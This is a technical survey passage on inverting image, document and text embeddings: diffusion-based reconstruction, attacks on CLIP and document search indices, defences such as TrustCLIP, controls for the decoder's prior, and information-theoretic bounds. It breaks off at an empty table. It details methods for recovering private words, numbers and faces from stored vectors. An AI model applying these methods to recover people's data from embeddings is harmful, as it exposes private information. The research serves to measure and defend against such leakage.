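Diffusion models generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Visual Secrets*, used one to restrict Mahendran and Vedaldi's search to realistic pictures. The program adjusts the noise $v$ from which the model starts, and leaves the pixels to the model:

$$v^* = \arg\min_v \lVert F(D(v))-z\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(D(v)).$$

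Here $z$ holds the observed features, $F$ is the target network up to the chosen layer, and $D(v)$ is the picture that the diffusion model makes from $v$. The last term penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The program rescales $v$ every round so that it still resembles the noise the model was trained on. It runs for 1,500 rounds, and the diffusion model takes 20 steps to produce each round's picture.

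Zhang and colleagues compared this with adjusting the pixels directly. They inverted the features of 100 ImageNet photographs at several layers of ResNet-50, a CNN, and of a Vision Transformer (ViT), both trained to classify pictures. They also inverted the output of CLIP.

| Features | SSIM, adjusting pixels | SSIM, diffusion search | PSNR, adjusting pixels | PSNR, diffusion search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
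| ResNet-50, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 28.9 | 40.2 |
| ResNet-50, layer 24 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 15.3 | 37.0 |
| ResNet-50, layer 36 | 0.09 | 0.88 | 8.0 | 29.9 |
| ResNet-50, layer 48 | – | 0.03 | – | 5.2 |
| ViT-base, layer 3 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 28.5 | 42.6 |
| ViT-base, layer 5 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 9.4 | 32.5 |
| ViT-base, layer 8 | – | 0.02 | – | 4.3 |
| CLIP, final output | 0.11 | 0.50 | 5.8 | 13.2 |

(The rows for layers 48 and 8 come from a separate test on photographs with plain backgrounds, ten each of sky, grassland and snow.)

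At layer 36 of ResNet-50, the pixel search fails almost completely, but the diffusion search produces a close likeness from the same features. As with Vec2Text's first guesses, the weaker method's failure does not mean the detail is gone.

Images are harder to rebuild from a ViT's later layers, even though the features don't shrink. Every layer has the same number of patch vectors, each of the same length, so layer 8 has as many numbers as layer 5. Later layers arrange the information differently and probably also retain less of it.

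The diffusion search most likely got stuck at layers 48 and 8, so its failures there don't show that the features had lost the detail. Its reconstructions had PSNRs of 4.3 and 5.2 dB. A plain mid-grey picture always scores at least 6 dB, because no pixel is wrong by more than half the brightness range, so the search did not find even the average brightness. Dosovitskiy and Brox also recovered colours from class probabilities, which come after the last layer, although they used a different network.

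When Zhang and colleagues gave the diffusion model a short description such as "blue sky", PSNR rose to about 15 dB and SSIM to between 0.54 and 0.59. Some of that gain comes from the description itself, because a generic blue sky already resembles a photograph that is mostly sky. Inverting four neighbouring video frames together, on the assumption that they look alike, raised PSNR by an average of 7.3 dB over inverting them separately.

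Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who can query the network but does not have its weights. This attacker collects 4,096 pictures with their features and trains a second network to predict the diffusion model's starting noise from the features. At layer 36 of ResNet-50, SSIM fell from 0.88 with the weights to 0.67 without them, a small drop compared with the gap between the two searches.

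These PSNR values may not be strictly comparable with those in other papers, because the formula that Zhang and colleagues print omits the usual squares. The omission is probably a misprint, but comparisons within their table are safer.

### What comes back from CLIP

CLIP's final output was much easier to invert than the late layers of the two classification networks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CLIP keeps more of the picture because it has to support many tasks, while a classifier can drop whatever doesn't help to name the object. The comparison gives this explanation some support, since inverting the classifiers' late layers failed even on photographs with plain backgrounds, which should be easier. But if the search caused those failures, they are weak evidence of what the classifiers kept.

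The CLIP result is hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues describe the vectors used in the search only as the encoder's "output features". The version of CLIP they used divides a picture into 49 patches and produces one vector for each, plus one for the whole picture. Each vector has 768 numbers. The model then converts the whole-picture vector into the pooled embedding, the 512 numbers that search systems compare with captions. "Output features" could mean the pooled embedding or the full set of 50 vectors, which contains 38,400 numbers. An SSIM of 0.50 would be remarkable for the pooled embedding but much less so for the full set.

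If Zhang and colleagues used the standard formula, the PSNR of 13.2 dB for CLIP's reconstructions is no better than that of the failed attack on small photographs described earlier. But the CLIP reconstructions have a much higher SSIM, so they seem to have roughly the right structures in roughly the right places, with many wrong pixel values.

Athanasiou, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TrustCLIP*, specify that their attacker has all 257 vectors from a larger version of CLIP, one for each of 256 patches and one for the whole picture. Each vector has 1,024 numbers, which makes 263,168 in total, more than the picture has colour values. The decoder is Stable Diffusion, a public diffusion model that normally takes a text prompt. An add-on called IP-Adapter converts the CLIP vectors into the form that Stable Diffusion uses for text. Athanasiou and colleagues trained the add-on and left the diffusion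 model unchanged.

On photographs from SUN397, a collection of scenes in 397 categories, the reconstructions had an average PSNR of 13.6 dB and an SSIM of 0.29. These scores indicate a poor pixel-level match, but in the published examples the reconstructions keep the layout of the scene and people's poses and apparent age, gender and expression, and some faces remain recognisable. A face that is shifted slightly and lit a little differently scores badly on both measures but can still be recognisable. Face-recognition systems, as Zhang and colleagues describe them, identify a person by comparing a new embedding with stored ones, so their embeddings have to preserve whatever distinguishes one face from another.

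Athanasiou and colleagues then tried to remove the visual detail without harming the features' usefulness. They placed a small network after CLIP, which changes each vector $z$ to $\tilde z = z + f(z)$, and trained it together with a classifier to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\tilde z) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}\big(x, G(\tilde z)\big).$$

The first term is the classifier's error. The second is the difference between the original picture $x$ and the attacker's reconstruction $G(\tilde z)$, which is subtracted, so a larger difference lowers the total. With one setting, classification accuracy fell only from 83.4% to 82.8%, while the reconstructions lost faces, textures and distinctive colours but kept the general kind of scene. Random changes of the same overall size reduced accuracy to 12.5%. The information that identifies a scene is therefore at least partly separable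 from the information the diffusion decoder needs to reconstruct the scene's details.

It is less clear whether the detail is gone. Athanasiou and colleagues tested their method against other attackers and concluded that it reduces the recoverable information itself. DreamSim, in the last column, is a learned measure of how different two pictures look, so lower values mean the pictures look more alike.

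| Decoder | CLIP vectors | PSNR | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion with IP-Adapter | Unprotected | 13.6 | 0.22 |
| The same, retrained on protected vectors | Protected | 11.0 | 0.80 |
| CNN decoder | Unprotected | 14.4 | 0.36 |
| CNN decoder | Protected | 13.8 | 0.45 |

Protection greatly weakens the diffusion decoder but lowers the CNN decoder's PSNR by only 0.6 dB. With protected vectors, the CNN decoder has a slightly higher PSNR than the diffusion decoder has with unprotected ones. This is evidence against the conclusion that the information has gone. The protection may instead work mainly against the type of attacker used to train it. The table also shows that a measure can favour one type of decoder. On unprotected vectors, the CNN has the better PSNR and the diffusion model has the better likeness, as one would expect if the CNN's output is closer to an average of the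 possible pictures.

Results from LLaVA-SP are evidence that ordinary applications use the detail. In this system, a language model answers questions about a picture from its CLIP vectors. With protected vectors, its scores for saying whether an object is present did not change, but its scores fell by 14.5% for counting objects and by 12.2% for reading text in pictures. The unprotected vectors must have helped the language model to count and read, although nobody trained CLIP to reconstruct objects or letters.

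### A single vector

In *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) set out to show that a small classifier trained on embeddings can leak its training pictures. They trained classifiers on the embeddings of 100 photographs of food, animals or plants, recovered approximate embeddings from the classifiers' weights, and turned each one, a vector of 768 numbers, into a picture. Some of the errors in the pictures therefore come from recovering the embeddings and are not evidence of what the original embeddings held.

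The second stage resembles Mahendran and Vedaldi's search but uses a different prior. The picture is the output of an untrained CNN, and the program adjusts the network's weights until the picture's embedding points in the same direction as the target. Such networks produce smooth, natural-looking shapes more readily than noise, even without training on photographs. Inverting one vector took about half an hour on a graphics card.

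The results depended strongly on the encoder. DINO and a ViT trained with category labels gave the best pictures, many of which clearly resembled particular training photographs. Tumanyan and colleagues, whose work Oz and colleagues built on, had already found that DINO's single vector retains a good deal of information about visual appearance. DINO's successor, DINOv2, was harder to invert, and the method worked poorly on CLIP. All four encoders produced vectors of the same length, so length cannot explain the differences.

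For CLIP, Oz and colleagues used an unCLIP generator, a design OpenAI introduced in 2022 with DALL·E 2. Its decoder is a diffusion model that turns noise into a picture, conditioned on a CLIP image embedding. Each run starts from different noise, so one embedding gives many different pictures. These typically share their subject and style but differ in smaller details, such as the exact arrangement of objects. The embedding, as this decoder uses it, does not determine the details that vary, while those that stay the same could come from either the embedding or the decoder's own biases.

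With this generator, Oz and colleagues produced natural-looking pictures that often showed the same kind of thing as the original, such as the same class of dish, without being close copies. They found CLIP harder to invert than networks trained to classify, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found it easier. Both could be right if Zhang and colleagues used CLIP's patch vectors, because the patches would supply the layout that a single vector lacks. The difference in priors could also matter, since an untrained network does less than a diffusion model to keep the search among realistic pictures, and CLIP may give matching vectors to more patterns that don't look like anything. A direct test would apply the same search to the pooled vector and the patch vectors of one encoder.

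Some published "inversions" of CLIP do not start from a picture at all. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, embedded a written prompt $p$ with CLIP's text encoder $T$ and adjusted an image, starting from noise, to maximise

$$\cos\big(V(A(x)),\,T(p)\big) + \mathrm{Reg}(x).$$

Here $V$ is CLIP's image encoder and $\mathrm{Reg}$ discourages unnatural pixels. $A$ makes a random change to the image in each round, such as a shift in its colours, so the image must match the prompt under many variations. There is no original picture to compare the result with, and so no detail that the encoder could have kept or lost.

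Such images show which visual features CLIP associates with particular words. The prompt "an interested person" produced a figure with enlarged ears. Of 100 images made for "a successful student in university", another version of CLIP classified 98% as showing a man. These results reflect the training data and the biases CLIP learned from it. No particular photograph's embedding is used to make the images, though some are striking enough to be mistaken for recovered photographs, especially when the prompt names a celebrity and the face is recognisable. A recognisable face shows that CLIP connects it with the celebrity's name.

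### Pages of text

Printed pages allow a stricter test than photographs, because a program can read the reconstruction and count the correct words. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* attacks a search system that stores a vector of 320 numbers for each square of 32 by 32 pixels. A page has 1,241 vectors on average, which hold about 400,000 numbers, while its pixels hold 3.8 million colour values. Unlike the CLIP vectors in *TrustCLIP*, these vectors therefore compress the image, to about a tenth as many numbers.

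The attacker starts with only the stored vectors and a set of public encoders. Comparing the vectors with those of public pages identified the right encoder among 13 candidates in all 26,000 trials. The attacker can also work out the page's shape from the vectors, which are stored row by row. A patch tends to resemble the one directly below it, so similarity peaks between vectors exactly one row apart. This method gave the right shape for 99.2% of pages.

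The decoder, trained on 683,000 public pages, generates the page from noise. For a page in compressed form $x_0$ and random noise $x_1$, training uses mixtures of the two,

$$x_t = t\,x_0 + (1-t)\,x_1,$$

and teaches a network $v_\theta$ to predict the direction from noise to page, given the stored vectors $C$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t,C)-(x_0-x_1)\rVert^2.$$

This is still a squared error, so the network still averages over whatever is uncertain. But it averages only over what is uncertain given the partly formed page $x_t$, and that uncertainty shrinks at every step, so the method avoids the blur that a single-pass decoder would leave on each letter.

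The test used 2,000 pages from eight fields, including finance, physics and pharmaceuticals. It counted words and also checked whether the search system could find the source page when given the reconstruction as a query. The "sensitive tokens" in the table are numbers, capitalised words and acronyms.

| Stored vectors | Vectors per page | Words recovered | Sensitive tokens recovered | Source page ranked first among 19,252 |
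|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, in order | 1,241 | 47.4% | 45.0% | 98.4% |
| Pooled by a factor of 3 | 413 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Pooled by a factor of 9 | 137 | 8.1% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Shuffled | 1,241 | 8.4% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| Shuffled, then put back in order | 1,241 | 23.1% | 21.2% | 93.5% |
| Baseline: most similar training page | – | 23.4% | 14.6% | 19.9% |

The baseline returns the public page whose vectors are closest to the target's. It gets 23.4% of the words right because similar pages share common words and standard phrases. Reconstruction from the complete vectors gets 47.4%, and the gap is wider for sensitive tokens, which are harder to get right by chance. Without any stored vectors, the decoder produced almost none of the right words. In one statistical table, the reconstruction got 59 of 60 numbers right and changed a 58 to a 53. A reader could not have spotted the error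 because the wrong digit looked as sharp as the correct ones.

Ranking the source page first is easier than recovering its words. The test could also be circular, because the same encoder is used to produce the vectors and evaluate the result. However, a second encoder that wasn't used to produce the vectors still ranked the source page first for 97.7% of the reconstructions. Many reconstructions with hardly any readable words also passed this test, perhaps because some of their letters were too malformed for a program to read but close enough for an encoder to match.

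Pooling here merges similar vectors, leaving 137 or 413 per page rather than one. The vectors merged together can come from different parts of the page, so the resulting vectors no longer have definite positions. The search system keeps 97.8% of its ranking quality at a pooling factor of 9, but the attack falls below the baseline.

The drop in word recovery after pooling may come from losing the vectors' positions rather than the words themselves. Shuffling leaves every vector intact and removes only the order, which for 1,241 vectors amounts to about 11,000 bits, compared with more than six million bits for the vectors themselves at 16 bits per number. Yet word recovery falls to the same 8%. Losing the positions is therefore enough to produce the whole drop, so the low scores after pooling don't show how much of the wording the merged vectors retain. The attack did not include a step for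 working out the positions of pooled vectors.

The original positions of shuffled vectors can be approximately recovered. Each vector comes from a network that processes the whole page, and it retains some information about where its patch was. A second network, trained on public pages, predicts the row and column of every vector from the whole shuffled set. The program then assigns each vector to a different place on the page to fit the predictions as closely as possible. The predictions were off by an average of 1.8 rows and 4.5 columns, compared with 12.6 and 11.3 for a random order.

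The reconstruction was accurate enough to identify 93.5% of the pages but not to read them well. Word recovery only equalled the baseline, though recovery of sensitive tokens exceeded it by 6.6 percentage points. Many recovered words appeared on the wrong lines. An error of four columns is 128 pixels, which is easily enough to break a word apart but leaves the general look of a page intact.

The 47% figure also applies to only one encoder. When the same attack targeted a second document encoder, which takes in pages at a lower resolution and stores fewer vectors, it recovered 7.9% of the words, far below the baseline of 22.3%. Still, 70.2% of the reconstructions ranked their source page first. The second decoder had less training data, but a decoder for the first encoder trained on the same smaller collections recovered 55.5% of the words, more than the main decoder did. The difference must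 therefore come from the encoders or from how well this attack suits them. The experiment cannot separate the effects of resolution, number of vectors and encoder training.

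## How much of a reconstruction comes from the decoder and not the vector?

A decoder can produce a fluent sentence or a sharp picture from very little information. It fills in whatever the vector doesn't specify with details typical of the texts or pictures it was trained on. For example, an image generator given only the label "dog" can still draw individual hairs. A plausible detail in a reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the encoder kept that detail.

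The decoder can also supply much of the realism in pictures reconstructed from brain scans. Some methods translate scans of people looking at photographs into CLIP features and other image features, from which a diffusion model draws a picture. Shirakawa and colleagues examined two such methods in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024). According to *Phantom Evidence* (2026), they traced the realism of the pictures mainly to the diffusion model's prior and to the sorting of scans into categories from the training data. A review, *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), adds that even randomised brain data can yield convincing pictures if someone generates many and keeps the best.

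If a vector reveals only that a text is a German painter's biography and that it includes a birth date, the decoder can still write "11 August 1974", because it has learned the format of such dates. But a century has about 36,500 dates, so a random guess would almost always be wrong. Even a decoder that favoured the most likely years might be right only once in 10,000 attempts.

*Phantom Evidence* weighs a result by how much more probable it is if the information was there than if it was not:

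$$\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{the date is in the vector})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{the date is not in the vector})}.$$

The probability that the decoder writes a date when the vector contains that information can be divided by the probability that it does so when the vector doesn't. For any plausible date, this ratio is about 1, since the decoder would write one in both cases. For the correct date, the probability without the information is about 1 in 10,000. If the decoder writes the correct date half the time when the vector contains it, the ratio is 5,000.

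### Controls and what they test

Researchers can estimate the decoder's share by changing what it receives or by comparing its output with something simpler.

| Control | What the researcher does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No embedding | Replaces the vector with zeros or a placeholder | How much the prior can do alone |
| Another input's embedding | Gives the decoder a genuine vector from a different text or picture | Whether the decoder needs this particular vector |
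| Nearest training example | Returns the training item whose vector is closest to the target | Whether the attack recovers more than a similar known item would supply |
| Re-embedding | Embeds the output and compares the result with the target | Whether the encoder can tell the output from the original |
| Several samples | Decodes the same vector several times | Which details this decoder leaves open |
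| Unpredictable inputs | Embeds passwords, invented names or random strings | Whether detail comes back when the prior cannot supply it |

Elaasar and Lopes say their study of commercial encoders lacks the first three. They conclude that their experiments do not separate the embedding's contribution from the decoder's prior.

The omission matters less for the exact-match rates than for BLEU and BERTScore, which also give credit for common phrases and a familiar style. Without an embedding, the decoder has no information that distinguishes one test text from another. If the 800 texts in a category are all different, it would match at most one of them on average, or 0.125%. The reported exact-match rates of 6% to 47% are far above that.

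A no-embedding control can produce a surprisingly high score. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embedding Benchmark*, trained a language model to answer questions about a picture from a single pooled embedding. Their test has 900 questions about ordinary scenes, text in photographs, and documents. These are the scores for one of their encoders, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B:

| What the decoder received with the question | Score out of 100 |
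|---|---|
| The picture's own embedding | 32.9 |
| No embedding, in training or in the test | 22.0 |
| Another picture's embedding | 21.1 |
| A vector of zeros | 20.3 |

The decoder could get two-thirds of its score without any information about the picture, presumably because many of the questions have only a few likely answers. The embedding contributes the remaining 11 points. The second row is the fairest comparison, since a decoder trained only with real embeddings may do badly on zeros because they are unfamiliar.

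A related problem arises when researchers use a model to describe a language model's internal vectors in words. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) finds that, on some tasks, the describing model does as well when given the original input text instead of the vectors. On those tasks, a correct description is not evidence that the model read anything from the vectors.

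Nearest-neighbour baselines exposed a similar weakness in work on three-dimensional shapes. In *What Do Single-view 3D Reconstruction Networks Learn?*, Tatarchenko, Richter and colleagues (2019) compared networks that build a shape from one photograph with a program that only retrieves a shape from the training data. In their opening example, the retrieved shape had an overlap score of 0.57 with the true one, while three reconstruction networks scored 0.38 to 0.47. Overall, the networks were statistically indistinguishable from simple recognition baselines. Tatarchenko and colleagues concluded that the networks recognised the kind of object in the photograph and did not really reconstruct it.

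The document attack described earlier had the same problem with its second encoder, where it recovered fewer words than the nearest training page supplied. Finding that page also requires the stored vectors, so this baseline measures how many words an attacker gets from knowing roughly what a page is like. An attack that falls below it may still have learned something from the vectors.

Other results in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* suggest that the attack recovered some information about the wording. Turning its output into the original text took single-character changes equal to 72% of the original's length, compared with 86% for the baseline. The attack therefore got more of the right characters in the right order, but it seldom got a whole word right. Without any vectors, the same decoder recovered 0.1% of the words.

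Drawing several samples can show which details the decoder makes up. On the first encoder, two reconstructions of the same page had a word F1 of 0.476 with each other and 0.480 with the original. The paper infers that the words they share come from the original, which is probably right but doesn't follow from the averages alone. If each sample had a random 48% of the words right, only about 23% would be right in both, and repeated mistakes would have to explain the rest of their agreement. Counting the wrong words that appear in both samples would show how much of the agreement comes from repeated mistakes.

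Agreement between samples can also mislead, because a decoder with a strong prior may make the same guess every time. Variation is more informative. If the date of birth changes from sample to sample, this decoder has not recovered it from the vector, although another might.

### What a matching re-embedding shows

Many inversion methods check their output by embedding it again. If the encoder $\phi$ gives the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ the same vector as the original $x$, then both belong to the set

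$$\{x' : \phi(x') = e\}$$

of inputs that produce the target vector $e$. The match shows that the encoder cannot tell $\hat{x}$ from $x$. It does not show that a person would find them similar, because the set may contain very different inputs. As the early work on image inversion found, it can even contain patterns that show nothing recognisable.

A close match between embeddings is especially weak evidence if the program searched for it. Vec2Text keeps the texts whose embeddings are closest to the target, so a high cosine similarity mainly shows that the search worked. *Phantom Evidence* makes the same point about methods that optimise CLIP features and then use CLIP features to identify the picture. That test measures the method's internal consistency, not whether the picture resembles the original.

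For text, an exact match is still persuasive because ordinary sentences rarely share an embedding. A near match is not enough. For example, the reconstructed biography of Nabo Gass came very close to its target but still had two details wrong.

Re-embedding is more reliable for rejecting a reconstruction than for confirming one. If the encoder always gives the same input the same vector, a reconstruction with a clearly different vector cannot be the original.

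Using a second encoder, as in the document attack, makes the test less circular. However, both encoders in that attack were built on Qwen models, so they may miss some of the same details.

### Names, dates and exact wording

The objection has a subtler version for text. A decoder might recover the name "Nabo Gass" from the vector but supply his date of birth from a biography in its training data. The date would be correct even though the vector didn't contain it.

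The round-by-round example is evidence against this explanation. The first guess had the right name but the wrong date and town, so the name alone was not enough to produce them. The correct details appeared only after the corrector had compared the guess's embedding with the target. Morris and colleagues also show an exact reconstruction of a passage from a June 2023 Wikipedia article. The language model and training passages behind their decoders are several years older, so the decoders could not have memorised that passage. These are only two examples, both chosen by the researchers, but neither would be likely if the decoders relied on memory.

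The recovered passwords, and details that no training text could supply, such as the invented names in the clinical notes, are better evidence that the information came from the vector. The decoder's prior can make common names and familiar password patterns more likely, but it can't determine which one belongs to a particular vector.

The contribution of the decoder's prior is easier to see in the words between specific details than in the details themselves. Once a decoder has "German" and "painter", it needs little more information to write "is a German painter". A vector can therefore allow an exact reconstruction without specifying every word separately, as long as it contains enough information to distinguish the original from other texts the decoder is likely to produce.

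For the same reason, word-overlap scores on long texts are harder to interpret. Vec2Text's token F1 of 51.5 on news articles counts matches on words such as "the" and "of", which any two articles share. Morris and colleagues compare this score only with their first decoder's, which also receives the vector. Scoring an unrelated news article against the original would show how much of the 51.5 is specific to the right article.

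A better decoder can also raise these scores without extracting anything more from the vector. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025), the paper on ZSInvert, describes a correction model that combines several rough reconstructions into one text without receiving the target embedding. The model was trained on reconstructions for a single encoder, but it improved word overlap for every encoder tested. Its only information about the original text came from the rough reconstructions, so the improvement came from what it had learned about language and typical errors.

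### Convincing pictures

For images, a closer pixel match is stronger evidence that the detail came from the vector and not the decoder. Reconstructions from an early layer of ResNet-50 reached a PSNR of about 40 dB, or a typical pixel error of about 1% of the brightness range. A decoder could not guess a particular photograph that accurately from its prior alone.

A PSNR of 13 dB, as in the CLIP reconstructions, is very different. Suppose someone replaces a photograph with a plain rectangle of its average colour. The mean squared error is then the variance of the pixel values. If their standard deviation is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, as it might be in a photograph with ordinary contrast, the rectangle scores

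$$10\log_{10}\frac{1}{0.25^2} \approx 12\ \text{dB}.$$

A sharp, convincing picture at 13 dB may therefore be hardly closer to the original, pixel by pixel, than a plain rectangle. Its SSIM of 0.50 is better evidence that the layout is right, but the generator could have supplied many of the finer details.

The comparisons by Zhang and colleagues do not separate the decoder's contribution from the vector's. On CLIP's features, searching with only the last stage of the diffusion model reached an SSIM of 0.33, between the scores for adjusting the pixels and for using the whole model. All three searches used the correct features, so the improvement shows that a good prior helps, but not how much of the final picture came from it. Running the same search on the features of a different photograph of the same kind of scene would help separate the two. If the output resembled the original photograph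 almost as well, the score would mostly reflect the kind of scene.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with descriptions such as "blue sky" showed that a prior can raise PSNR by about 10 dB with no change to the features. A prior can also introduce errors. When they described another photograph as a yellow pickup by the road, the diffusion model drew a vehicle with the wrong shape, texture and position, and the reconstruction did not improve.

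Tests that ask someone to pick the original from several candidates need equally careful design. *Seeing Without Seeing* points out that recognising the category is enough if the candidates come from different categories. Picking the right dog from 100 photographs of similar dogs is much harder. *Phantom Evidence* assumes, as an illustration, that a genuine reconstruction passes a hard test with 100 candidates about 90% of the time, while a spurious one passes 1% of the time. Under these assumptions, a genuine reconstruction is about 90 times as likely to pass, so the test is far more informative than a judgement that the picture looks real.

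Document pages are closer to text in this respect, because each word is either right or wrong. To limit the prior's influence, the document attack was trained without the additional losses that make pictures look more realistic, since these could encourage the decoder to produce text that the vectors did not contain. When the attack put vectors in the wrong places, the words they encoded moved with them, which is hard to explain unless the words came from those vectors.

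How much the vectors contribute to a reconstruction still depends on the pages. English annual reports repeat so many standard phrases that the nearest training page supplied 40.0% of the words, while the attack recovered only 44.2%. Across all fields, the gap between the two was 24 percentage points.

### When inversion fails

If even one decoder reliably recovers unpredictable details, that is enough to show that they can be read from the vector. A decoder's failure is much weaker evidence that they can't, because the decoder may be too small, poorly trained or badly matched to the input. A better one may succeed, as Vec2Text did where a GPT-2 decoder had failed.

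Even the way a program samples from a trained decoder can change the result. The document attack makes two predictions at each step, $v_c$ with the stored vectors and $v_u$ without them, and combines them as

$$v_u + \gamma(v_c - v_u).$$

Setting $\gamma$ above 1 exaggerates the vectors' contribution. With the same vectors and trained decoder, raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 4 increased the share of recovered words on 100 validation pages from 30.5% to 47.5%.

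The score also depends on how the decoder is trained. In a preliminary test by Li, Yang and colleagues, a decoder given the same image embeddings scored 38.0 when they trained only small additions to its weights, a method called LoRA, and 57.0 when they trained all of its weights. These scores can't be compared with the 32.9 above because the test used an earlier set of questions. Anyone who had used only LoRA would have underestimated what a decoder can do with those embeddings. However, some of the 19-point difference may come from better guessing, because full training can also help the decoder answer without using the image.

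Larger decoders raise the same difficulty. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reconstructs text from the internal vectors of the language model Llama 3.1. With those vectors fixed, reconstructions captured both gist and detail better as the decoder grew from 0.6 to 24 billion parameters. The larger decoders probably extract more information from the vectors, but they are also better at predicting likely text without them. Each decoder size therefore needs its own no-embedding control.

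*Seeing Without Seeing* proposes a "recovery check", in which a researcher gives the generator the true features of a picture and sees whether the picture comes back. If it doesn't, the generator limits the result however good the earlier steps are. The document attack passed a similar test. Its image generator works on a compressed version of each page, and compressing and restoring the original pages preserved 96% of the words for the first encoder and 90% for the second. Compression therefore cannot explain why the attack recovered so few words from the second encoder's vectors, but the part of the decoder that reads those vectors could still be too weak.

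Comparing the vectors of different inputs is a better way to show that a detail is absent than trying more decoders. If two biographies that differ only in the date of birth get the same vector, no decoder can recover the date from it. If the vectors differ, they retain some information about the difference, even if no decoder has yet recovered it.

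## How much information does a successful inversion prove?

Vec2Text recovers 92% of 32-token passages exactly from GTR-base's vectors. If English text carries about 4 bits per token, those vectors must hold at least 90 to 120 bits about the average passage. That is most of the information in such a short text, but only about 1% of the vector's capacity. This estimate is a minimum, so the vectors may hold more. It also doesn't show whether a search engine that compares the vectors uses that information.

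### A vector larger than its text

A GTR-base embedding has 768 numbers, which take up 12,288 bits at 16 bits each. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so a 32-token text needs at most 479 bits, even if the tokens are random. The embedding is about 26 times that size.

It is therefore wrong to call the embedding of a short text "compressed". The vector has room for about 820 random tokens, or about 3,000 tokens of ordinary English, which is more predictable. The longest passages that Morris and colleagues tested had 128 tokens. Pooled image embeddings, however, are much smaller than their images.

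The size of a vector is only an upper limit on the information it holds, so a vector large enough to store a text may not contain it. An encoder could give thousands of texts the same vector, and limited precision may make the last few bits of each number useless.

### From exact matches to bits

Entropy measures the uncertainty about a text $X$ before anyone sees its embedding. If $p(x)$ is the probability of each possible text $x$, the entropy in bits is

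$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A text chosen from 1,024 equally likely ones has an entropy of 10 bits. Mutual information is the amount by which the embedding $E$ reduces this uncertainty:

$$I(X;E) = H(X) - H(X\mid E),$$

where $H(X\mid E)$ is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the embedding. If every possible text has its own vector, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information equals $H(X)$.

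Nobody can calculate $H(X\mid E)$ directly for real text, but a decoder's error rate limits how large it can be. Suppose a decoder gets the whole text wrong in a share $P$ of cases. Someone who has its output and wants to be certain of the original first needs to know whether the output is right. That takes at most

$$h(P) = -P\log_2 P-(1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

bits on average. If the output is right, nothing more is needed. If it is wrong, the original is one of the $|\mathcal{X}|-1$ other possible texts, and identifying it takes at most $\log_2(|\mathcal{X}|-1)$ bits. Adding these up gives Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, and with it a lower bound on the mutual information:

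$$I(X;E) \ge H(X) - h(P) - P\log_2(|\mathcal{X}|-1).$$

The bound also holds for Vec2Text, because its queries to the encoder add nothing about the original text.

The bound needs a value for $H(X)$. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, reports a next-token prediction score on web text that works out at about 4.1 bits per token. At 4 bits per token, a 32-token passage has an entropy of 128 bits. With GTR-base's error rate of 0.08, the bound is

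$$128 - 0.4 - 0.08\times 479 \approx 89 \text{ bits}.$$

The assumed 4 bits per token could be too high or too low. A language model's score overstates the true entropy, because a better model would predict the same text more accurately. But Badger's model used a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens, so its tokens were shorter than those in a vocabulary of 32,000 and probably carried less information each. The first tokens of a short passage are also harder to predict because they have little context. At 3 bits per token the bound falls to 57 bits, and at 5 it rises to 121.

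The result also depends on which texts count as possible. If the test passages had come from the decoder's five million training passages, identifying one would take only 22 bits. A decoder that had memorised those passages could write them out in full from vectors that held very little information. Morris and colleagues tested on held-out passages, so this explanation is unlikely.

Fano's inequality is much less helpful for longer texts. For ada-002 passages averaging 81 tokens, Vec2Text recovered 8% exactly, so $P$ is 0.92. The entropy at 4 bits per token is 324 bits, and telling all possible strings of 81 tokens apart takes 1,212. The bound becomes

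$$324 - 0.4 - 0.92\times 1{,}212 \approx -792 \text{ bits}.$$

Mutual information can't be negative, so a negative lower bound tells us nothing. The inequality assumes that whenever a reconstruction isn't exact, the original could be any string of tokens, including gibberish. It ignores how close the reconstruction came, yet these reconstructions had a token F1 of 84. At 4 bits per token, the bound rises above zero only when more than about 73% of texts match exactly, which is higher than even ada-002's 60.9% at 32 tokens.

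### Using the decoder's probabilities

The probability that a decoder assigns to the correct text gives a better estimate. For any decoder that assigns probabilities $q(x\mid e)$,

$$I(X;E) \ge H(X) - \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(X\mid E)\big].$$

The last term is the average number of bits needed to specify the original text using the decoder's probabilities. It can't be smaller than $H(X\mid E)$, because no set of probabilities gives a lower average than the true ones. It is also the usual training loss of a language model, converted to bits and summed over the whole text.

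This measure counts partial success. Suppose a decoder gives each correct token of an 81-token passage a probability of one half. Specifying the passage then takes 81 bits instead of 324, so the vector must have supplied about 243. Yet only one in $2^{81}$ texts sampled from this decoder would match the original exactly.

Morris and colleagues trained their first decoder to maximise this probability, but they report match scores and cosine similarities. Their best results also come from a search that returns a text without a probability, though one is easy to add. For example, a decoder could assign a probability of 0.92 to Vec2Text's reconstruction and spread the other 0.08 over all texts according to an ordinary language model. Specifying the original would then take 0.1 bits when the reconstruction is right, and 3.6 bits plus the 128 needed with the language model alone when it is wrong.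 The average is 10.6 bits, so the vector supplied about 117 of the 128.

The same calculation works for the other results, with a probability that matches each success rate:

| Encoder and length | Exact match | Entropy at 4 bits per token | Bound from Fano's inequality | Estimate from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
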